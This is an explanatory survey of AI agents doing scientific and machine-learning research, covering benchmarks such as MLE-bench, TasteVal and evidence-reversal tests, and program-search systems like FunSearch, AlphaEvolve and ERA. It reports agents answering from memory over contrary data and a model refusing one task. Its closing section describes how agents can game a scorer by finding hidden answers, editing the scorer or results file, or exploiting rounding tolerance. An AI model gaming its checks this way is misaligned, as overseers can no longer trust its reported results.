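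One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The benchmark's answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells, and the original data support it. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the second copy of the data. In the third, they swapped its values with those of PAX7, a muscle marker, so that PAX7 appeared to be the endothelial gene. They ran six agents on this question, for a total of 16 runs, and every run gave PECAM1 both on the original data and after the deletion. In three of the runs after the deletion, the agent also reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". After the swap, five runs changed to PAX7 and 11 stayed with PECAM1. The benchmark gives full marks to the 11 PECAM1 answers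 and no marks to the five PAX7 answers, although PAX7 is the answer the altered data support.

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of cases that meet three conditions. The agent must answer correctly on the original data. When the evidence is gone, it must change its answer or state that the data cannot decide. When the evidence points the other way, it must choose the option that the data now support. In symbols, this is

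P[ a(E) = k and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = k′ ]

where a is the agent's answer and E, W and R are the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The benchmark's answer is k, the option that the reversed data support is k′, and flag(W) means the agent stated that the withdrawn data could not decide. On the hamstring question, three of the 16 runs met all three conditions.

Across the 18 questions, three Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and a short background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Two GPT-5.6 models showed the same pattern:

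| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Part of the drop comes from the format of the questions. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit, because they had to pick an option and could often rule out the other three. Zhang and Li repeated the experiment with an extra option stating that the data were insufficient. The agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and in none of the runs with the original data, and their credit for the old answer fell to 31%.

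A good scientist would doubt some of the reversed data. In one task, Zhang and Li moved the activity of a gene called RHO from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 decided that the RHO column looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from general knowledge. This counts against the model, even though it is reasonable to doubt data that conflict with well-established biology. However, most of the runs that kept the old answer did not mention any conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%). Justified suspicion therefore probably explains some of the failures but not most of them.

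In a follow-up on ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, which produced the best evidence that prior knowledge was interfering. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but with data it barely changed, from 94% to 91%. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. They were therefore able to do the analysis, but when they recognised the genes, they often answered from what they already knew.

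These questions needed only simple analysis. Zhang and Li also used four artificial genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, which leave agents little to recall from memory. The agents' answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other, but were usually not precise enough to pass. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time, Sonnet 5 passed 17% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 never passed.

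Eighteen questions is a small sample. Each question accounts for more than five percentage points, and running the same question three times adds less information than running three different questions. Zhang and Li estimate that Opus 5.5's rate of following reversed evidence could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%, so the table's ranking of the models is unreliable. The sample also contains only questions that a single statistic can settle. These may be easier than most to answer from memory, which would exaggerate the problem. Still, every model shows a large gap between ordinary and evidence-grounded accuracy, and the effect of hiding the names is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten tasks.

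Reading an agent's work is not enough to detect the problem, because two agents could run the same analysis and give the same answer on the original data, yet respond differently if the data changed. When Zhang and Li had a language model grade the runs against the benchmark's answer, it usually scored runs that ignored reversed evidence above runs that followed it. This largely stopped when they told the grader to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis did not support.

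### What a correct answer shows

In the original BAISBench data, the evidence matches textbook knowledge, so an agent can score 95% without showing how it would handle a conflict between the two. In research, such a conflict may be the discovery or just a mislabelled column, and a scientist needs to report and investigate it either way. A much larger study of 25,000 agent runs, by Ríos-García and colleagues, also examines how agents treat evidence.

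The physics problems are better evidence of research ability because the agents had to produce new, if minor, results. Even so, Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in a physicist's work. Someone first has to build a theory, decide what is worth asking about it and turn that question into a calculation, and often has to replace a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, agents are poor at switching problems in this way and, when asked to propose problems, dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They have not measured either weakness, but they wrote in October 2026 that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite nearly perfect scores on calculations.

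In mathematics, agents have made such breakthroughs. Chandra and colleagues cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly, and a proof settles it. When people have done that much of the work in advance, answering the question can itself be a major discovery. Smaller questions of this kind have long been used to train scientists. Until recently, some of the 50 physics problems could have been a student's first research project and a chance at an original result. Chandra and colleagues now advise supervisors to assign them only as exercises.

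## Systems that carry out predefined machine-learning tasks (2023 to 2026)

A machine-learning task rarely has a right answer that ends the work, as a physics calculation does, because someone might always find a program that scores a little higher. An agent therefore has to keep running experiments and using the scores to decide what to try next, often for a day or more. People still set the task, and the agent contributes the method.

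### MLAgentBench

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, was one of the first benchmarks for this kind of work. Its 13 tasks ranged from CIFAR-10, an old collection of small photographs to sort into ten classes, to BabyLM, a recent challenge to train a language model on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Each task came with a simple working program. The agent could read and edit files and run code, and it succeeded if its final program performed at least 10% better than the original.

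The best agent, based on Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%. Its rate was 100% on some well-established datasets and 0% on some recent Kaggle competitions. Huang and colleagues note that those competitions may have appeared after the model's training. The model may have relied on solutions it remembered, or the newer competitions may have been harder, and 13 tasks are too few to tell which. The 10% rule also did not show how the agents compared with people, because the starting programs were deliberately simple.

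By 2026 researchers were using predefined machine-learning tasks to train models as well as test them. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics, find suitable data and write a starting program and a scoring program for each. After automatic debugging, 555 of the resulting tasks ran properly. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, but on 35% of them it never beat its own starting program. The researchers trained smaller models on records of GPT-5's better attempts. The average MLAgentBench score of a model with 14 billion parameters rose from 0.13 to 0.42, although results varied widely between runs.

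### MLE-bench and its medals

MLE-bench, which showed the tenfold gap between scaffolds, compares agents with people. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, screened 586 of them by hand and kept 75. They estimated that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to each of 22 of these in under two hours, not counting training time, and would need more than ten hours for each of the hardest 15.

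Kaggle often keeps its test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the researchers divided the public training data into new training and test sets, usually holding back 10% for the test. They looked up where the agent's score would have placed on the competition's private leaderboard and awarded medals by Kaggle's rules. In a competition to predict New York taxi fares, for example, which 1,485 teams entered, gold goes to the top 12, silver to the top 74 and bronze to the top 148. Bronze is easier to earn in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, where it extends to the top 40%. The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal.

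At launch in October 2024, the best combination was AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, which won medals in 16.9% of attempts. That rose to 34.1% when the researchers gave it eight attempts at each competition and counted the best. Raising the time limit from 24 hours to 100 helped less, increasing GPT-4o's rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. A second graphics processor made no clear difference, and in the logs the researchers read, the agent never tried to use it.

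Winning solutions to many of these competitions are public, so a model could have learned them in training. To test this, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the old ones. This suggests that GPT-4o did not depend on recognising the competitions, but the result does not cover later models. Agents can also use techniques invented after the human entrants competed.

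### How AIDE searches

Before language models, tools for automated machine learning tried combinations of settings and model types from a list that an expert had drawn up. AIDE, built by the company Weco AI, searches among whole programs instead. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe it as looking for the program s with the highest score h(s), where h is usually accuracy on validation data. It stores every program it tries in a tree, with each new version attached to the one it came from. At each step, fixed rules choose one of three operations:

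- Draft. Until AIDE has enough starting points, it asks the base model for a short plan and a complete program that carries it out.
- Debug. If a program has crashed, AIDE can send the model the code and the error message and ask for a repair that keeps the same approach.
- Improve. Otherwise it takes the best working program and asks for exactly one change, such as a different training method, so that any difference in the score has an obvious cause.

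Suppose AIDE is given a sound-tagging task, such as the Kaggle competition with noisy labels. It writes three draft programs. Two score 0.48 and 0.52 on the validation data, and the third crashes because two arrays have different shapes. After a repair, the third scores 0.55, the highest so far. AIDE then prompts the model for one improvement to that program. The model adds label smoothing, which raises the score to 0.57. The next change lowers it to 0.54. AIDE keeps that version in the tree but starts the following step from the program that scored 0.57. When time runs out, it submits the program with the highest validation score.

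At each step, AIDE gives the model the program to work on, a few facts about the data and a summary of earlier attempts with their scores, rather than the full history. Many other agents add everything they have done to the prompt, which eventually fills up. AIDE also limits how long it spends on a broken program. *ConflictGuide* (2026), which still used AIDE as its search method, kept the settings of a 50% chance of debugging and at most three repairs in a row. The AI Scientist-v2 also adopted tree search to manage its experiments.

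In Weco's own test on 16 fairly simple competitions using tabular data, AIDE beat 51% of human entrants on average. A conventional automated tool beat 35%, and a person working with ChatGPT beat 41%. This result depended heavily on the choice of competitions. Chan and colleagues found that models from the time of AIDE's announcement would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of the MLE-bench competitions.

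It is less clear how much the tree search contributes. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks and found that a simple method, which always builds on the best program so far, nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Its analysis suggests that the simple method does well when many possible changes would help, and that wider search is more useful when few would.

### Why the highest score can mislead

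AIDE may try hundreds of programs and submit the one with the highest validation score. That score is partly luck. Suppose 500 programs would each classify 80% of new examples correctly, and chance typically moves each validation score by one percentage point, independently of the others. The highest score will then be about 83%, even though the program that received it is no better than the rest. The effect is usually smaller in practice because similar programs tend to misclassify the same examples.

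The search can also overfit, because every score gives the agent a little information about the validation examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how an agent that keeps adjusting its program in response to these scores could overfit unintentionally.

Early agents lost some medals by submitting weaker programs than others they had written. Chan and colleagues saw GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fall during a run because AIDE had replaced a better program with a worse one. A later study calculated that the share of attempts winning medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if agents could have chosen their final program by its test score.

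Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *AIRA2*, a paper on a system from Meta. In most earlier systems, agents split off their own validation data and reported their own scores. Two programs could be scored on different examples, so one could win because its examples were easier. Some programs also had bugs that produced perfect scores regardless of the data. The researchers took the scoring away from the agents. They fixed one split of the labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. They hid the labels in the last two parts from the agents.

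They measured results by the share of human entrants an agent beat, averaged over 30 of the MLE-bench competitions:

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Agents score themselves | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Extra time helped the agents when scoring was hidden, but two more days gained nothing when it was not. The researchers then tested whether the agents had overfitted to the data that guided the search. If so, choosing the final program using those data should have given worse results than choosing it using data the agents had never used, but the difference was marginal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that unreliable scoring, rather than memorised examples, caused most of what earlier researchers called overfitting, but they warn that real overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

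AIRA2 also replaced the rule of always improving the best program with a random choice weighted by rank. At the setting the researchers used, it picks the program at rank r out of N with a probability proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. With ten programs, it would choose the best 45% of the time and the second best 27%. Eight agents work at once, each on its own processor, and build on one another's programs. Without this sharing, the eight agents did about as well after 72 hours as a single agent that could build on its own earlier work.

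### MLE-bench in late 2026

By April 2026, the top entry on the public leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain had won medals in 77.8% of attempts, but its developers had stated that it used leaked test labels. The best entries not marked for leakage, from two different systems, were at 61.3%. In one competition with a leak, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include the username of the person who gave the pizza, which reveals the outcome. The maintainers list four competitions with leaks like this out of 75, which could account for only about five percentage points of the gap of more than 16. They plan to fix the faults in a second version.

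Later systems passed these scores. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reported medals in 60 of the 75 competitions (80.0%), the highest share so far. Praxist runs a group of agents in rounds. After each round, it sorts their findings into confirmed results, promising candidates, results that need checking and clues about failures, then uses these to plan the next round. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Google, reported medals in 70.7% of competitions in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. The paper called the second figure the highest on the full benchmark, although Praxist's was higher.

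Pro² Agent keeps a list of problems that may be holding the score back, with possible solutions and its confidence in each. It divides its confidence in each solution by one more than the number of times it has already worked on that problem, then tests the solution with the highest result, one change at a time. A solution with 80% confidence for a problem the agent has worked on three times gets 0.2, so the agent would first test a solution with 50% confidence for a problem it has not tried, which gets 0.5. If the score improves by the expected amount, the agent keeps the change and raises its confidence in the solution. Otherwise, it undoes the change and lowers its confidence.

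| Date | System | Attempts with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE with o1-preview | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo with o3 | 31.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis with GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% |
| August 2026 | Praxist | 80.0% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent, 48 hours | 76.0% |

These systems had different time limits and hardware, so small differences in the table mean little. The figures for Praxist and for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, also each come from a single pass through the competitions. Praxist won five more medals than Claude Code, which could be partly luck, though it also won 49 golds to Claude Code's 34. Praxist spent $3,054 on models, and Claude Code spent $38,370. In 2024, a scaffold designed for Kaggle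 won about twice as many medals as the better of two general-purpose ones. Two years later, a strong model in a general-purpose scaffold came close to the best specialised system, but cost twelve times as much.

Medals are also a coarse measure. In a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that an agent scoring 0.99996 there beats 87.7% of entrants but wins no medal. On a hard task, an agent can climb from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle without changing its medal count. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, among others, therefore prefer to report the share of entrants beaten.

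Agents that did well on Kaggle competitions did not do well in every field. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, 2026) tested AIDE and two similar agents on medical-imaging challenges, with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude as base models. Most of the agents' entries ranked at the very bottom compared with human experts. The agents lacked specialist knowledge and the engineering skill to process the data and train models within the limits. Newer models may do better, but an agent can evidently have a high average on MLE-bench and still do very poorly in some fields.

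### Equal time for people and agents

Kaggle entrants had weeks or months, while agents had a day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, designed *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) to compare people and agents over equal periods. It has seven environments, each with a starting program, a scorer and powerful graphics processors. In one, the task is to make a training script faster without changing its result. In another, it is to write a fast kernel, a low-level routine for a graphics processor. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

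With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The starting program counts as zero, and many experts had barely begun to improve on it by then. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The longest budgets were totals over several attempts, of which only the best counted. Agents could write and test ideas more than ten times as fast as people, but gained less from extra time. The kernel was an exception. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE's version beat the experts' versions even when the experts had more time.

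METR has since used these environments to help estimate the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The models it tested in 2024 are now long out of date, and newer tests on other tasks suggest that experts may no longer outperform agents over long periods.

*PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 published machine-learning papers. For each paper, the agent has to write code that reproduces the main results without looking at the original code. It also has to work out the many practical details that papers usually leave out. A language model marks each attempt against a detailed checklist. The best agent at launch scored 21%. In a comparison on three papers, researchers who had or were pursuing doctorates reached 41% after 48 hours, while the best agent reached 27%.

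### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

An agent could do well on any of these benchmarks by writing code quickly, by choosing good experiments, or both. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), who also worked on MLE-bench, separate these abilities in *TasteVal*. The system under test acts as the researcher, describing each experiment in words and interpreting the result. A second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts work through the same coding agent, which is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

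The eight tasks include selecting data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that later models cannot train on them. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours and use one H100, a powerful graphics processor, for 40 of them. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

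The main measure is how much computing time a model and the best expert each need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Averaged across the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, though with only eight tasks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone made almost no difference. Its attempts cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

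The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. The two rates can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows as the score rises, so a model that finds good ideas early can save many hours of computing and still finish only slightly ahead.

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions into four groups by the kind of idea they used: known recipes with adjusted settings, new combinations of known methods, methods with a changed part, and methods with a new part. None belonged to the last group, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones. The experts' solutions had no new parts either. Most of them (72%) combined known methods, and only 8% changed a part. The lack of new methods therefore doesn't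 show a difference between models and people. The tasks may reward good choices among known methods.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Earlier agents had the same weakness, which led them to choose programs that had scored well by chance.

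TasteVal measures how well a system designs experiments and learns from the results once it has a problem and a clear score. It deliberately leaves out coding, and it doesn't test the choice of problem. In a smaller test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The sample was too small to rule out chance, and the 0.54 figure is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, researchers often have to decide what to measure, so an advantage under TasteVal's normal conditions may not carry over fully to their work.

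### Automated research inside AI companies

The companies that build these models also use them for research, and some have published figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal a year earlier and, as Fortune (2026) noted, used its own metrics to decide that it had succeeded. The post gives no threshold for success that an outsider could check.

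By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human workday, summed across agents running in parallel. The figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, so four agents that spend an hour on the same failed idea add four hours to the total. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had much more computing power than the year before and can't say how much of the rise came from agents.

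OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Writing code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and experiment monitoring had grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal share, which is consistent with OpenAI's description that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. However, a small share of the text does not prove that agents contribute little to planning, since an important decision can fit in one sentence.

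The figures on interventions are a better guide to what the agents can do alone. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI reports that more complex tasks need more steering, so agents probably need at least as much help with the multi-day tasks included in its definition. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

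Google DeepMind described its own work similarly in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had seen no significant acceleration in its overall progress. However, The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. OpenAI counts interventions in research tasks and Google DeepMind counts code changes, so comparing their percentages doesn't reveal which company has automated more.

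Anthropic tested agents on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already identified each fault and found a way to measure it. No program can measure in the same way whether a proposed study is worth doing, so for its TASTE benchmark Anthropic had to rely on safety researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals. It estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

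## Program search guided by an automatic score (2023 to 2026)

Kaggle scores compare an agent with people who have already worked on the same task. Program search applies the same kind of automatic score to problems where nobody knows how good the best solution could be. A language model writes one program after another to raise the score, and anyone can confirm a new record by rerunning the scorer. The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

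### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, found new results on the cap set problem in mathematics. The problem concerns lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if their numbers in every position add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n. When n is 2, there are nine lists and the largest cap sets contain four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to n = 6. When n is 8, there are 6,561 lists and far too many collections to try.

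Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, did not ask the model for a cap set directly. They wrote a fixed program, called a skeleton, that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the list with the highest priority, skipping any list that would complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, and the scorer counts the lists in the final set. Each round has three steps:

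1. FunSearch picks two programs from its store, favouring those with high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt, with the weaker one first, and adds the heading of an empty third version, which the model completes.
3. It runs the new program. If the program takes too long, uses too much memory or produces invalid output, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise, it stores the program with its score.

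Suppose n is 3 and the better of the two programs gives every list the same priority. The skeleton then takes the lists in numerical order and keeps the eight that contain only 0s and 1s. The model writes a version that gives priority to any list whose third number equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3. Nine lists qualify, including (0,1,1) and (1,1,2), and no three of them form a line. The score rises from 8 to 9, which is the maximum for n = 3, and later prompts can build on the new program.

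A search that always used its best programs could get stuck on a group of similar ones that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations, called islands, and takes both programs in a prompt from the same island. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that have identical scores on every test and chooses a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score. At T = 1, a group that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. T falls as the island fills, which favors high-scoring groups more strongly, and returns to its starting value at regular intervals.

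For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found it. Since nobody had published a set this large, the model could not have reproduced it from its training data.

Reading the programs also helped researchers improve the results. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know the value of C. One FunSearch program raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the program treated certain groups of positions alike, so they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202. The best proven upper bound is 2.756, so the true value is still very uncertain.

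Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. In tests with 100,000 items, this rule used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the rule FunSearch found used 0.03% more. The new rule usually chooses a nearly full bin only if the item fits very tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill.

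For the method to work, people had to supply a fast scorer, a score that shows partial progress, and a small part of a program to improve.

### What AlphaEvolve added

FunSearch could improve one function of up to about 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones, and its prompts can include equations, papers and earlier results. It needs thousands of samples from the models, while FunSearch needed millions, so it can spend hours testing a single program. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores at once often improved the one they cared about most, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples. In ablations, results got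 worse without the stored programs, the extra information in prompts or the stronger model.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a way of combining two grids of numbers that is common in graphics and machine learning. The standard method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 grids and 64 for two 4×4 grids. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2×2 case with 7. Treating a 4×4 grid as a 2×2 grid of blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

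Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when each entry is a large block of numbers. With 4,096 × 4,096 grids, a computer can apply it six times, each time to smaller blocks. Since (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, this takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they either could not be repeated on blocks or worked only in an arithmetic with just two numbers.

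The 48 steps were found by a program that AlphaEvolve had improved, which searches for such methods by gradually reducing an error. The scorer ran each version of the program from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications in any method it found and how often it reached that number, which gave AlphaEvolve credit for partial progress. The scorer also rounded every number in a solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that was only approximately right would fail.

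The 48-step method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, so each multiplication takes more computation. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a change of coordinates that lets the method use only ordinary fractions. They also cite an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the number of additions and other quick operations to 204, but reports no measured gain in speed. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses the challenge of finding a 47-step method, and warns that raw computing power might produce one without giving any mathematical insight.

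For very large grids, multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at most about n^ω operations, and mathematicians have been lowering the best proven upper bound on ω for decades. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. An existing theorem turns any valid solution of a certain optimisation problem into a proven bound, so it works very well as an automatic scorer. The researchers' own reformulation and optimisation method produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that method produced the rest.

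Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, though many of the gains were tiny. Other systems have since caught up on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source alternative, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

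Google also uses some of the programs AlphaEvolve found. One helps assign jobs to machines in its data centres, a form of bin packing with two limits, processor capacity and memory. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the program gives that machine a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m). A machine where the job takes half of each scores −3, and one where it takes 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25. The program favours the first machine because the job would leave the second with free memory but little processor capacity to use it. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. Another program made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

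Setting up a search can still take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### ERA and scientific software

Much scientific software has a natural score, such as how closely a forecast matches what happened. Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, uses such scores to search for better programs. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the preprint *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

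ERA uses tree search, but it doesn't always build on its best program as AIDE does. At each step, it chooses the program u with the highest value of

r(u) + √N / (|T| × (1 + V(u)))

where r(u) ranks the program's score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and |T| is the number of programs so far. V(u) counts the visits to the program, including visits to programs derived from it, and N is the total of these counts. Suppose there are 100 programs and N is 900. If the best program has had nine visits, its value is 1 + 0.03 = 1.03. If the second best has had one, its value is 0.99 + 0.15 = 1.14, so ERA works on the second best. It can therefore return to a neglected program when its main line of work stops improving.

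Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on six kinds of problem, including some involving satellite images, brain activity in zebrafish and difficult integrals. One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories, removing differences caused by equipment and procedures without erasing biological ones. They gave ERA summaries of nine published methods, and its versions beat the originals in eight cases. The best one scored 14% higher than the top published method, mainly because it combined one method with a correction step from another. To avoid overfitting, they let ERA search on one dataset and compared the results on others.

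They then tried more ideas, for a total of 87 methods, and 40 of these beat every published method on the public leaderboard. Of the 55 methods that combined two existing ones, 29 beat every published method, compared with only one of the 12 based on ideas from AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses. In this small comparison, ERA was better at developing and merging known ideas than at using newly generated ones.

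In a test on past data, ERA's forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official combination of expert forecasts. Live forecasts are stronger evidence because nobody can adjust a program to results that do not exist yet. Google Research (2026) reports that its weekly forecasts for flu and COVID-19 in the 2025–26 season were at or near the top of both public leaderboards. The biostatistician who runs the leaderboards is a consultant on the project, but the forecasts and outcomes are public.

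Aygün and colleagues also compared ERA with taking the best of many separate attempts by the same model. Across five base models and two tasks, ERA did better in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was GPT-5 on the cell data, where the best separate attempt scored higher than any other combination of model and method. A stronger model can therefore reduce the need for search, though harder problems may still require it.

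One referee objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that five of the six problems involved prediction and that the first draft overstated its case for scientific discovery. A program can forecast hospital admissions well without explaining how a disease spreads. The referee also noted that scientists still have to design the scorer, which may be the hardest part in a new field. The revised paper distinguishes improving predictive models from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about theories and causes.

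### How programs exploit a scorer

A search keeps any program that raises the score, including one that exploits a fault in the scorer. In one Kaggle competition, a username in the data revealed the answer. An agent that can run commands on a computer has more opportunities to exploit such faults than FunSearch's model, which could only fill in a function. The agent might find the hidden answers, change the scorer or edit the file that records the results.

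Even a small tolerance for rounding errors can affect scores. A standard test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. One widely used scorer lets circles overlap by up to a millionth. If a program takes a perfect packing and enlarges every radius by half a millionth, each pair of touching circles overlaps by exactly the amount allowed. The sum rises by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013, although the packing is no better.

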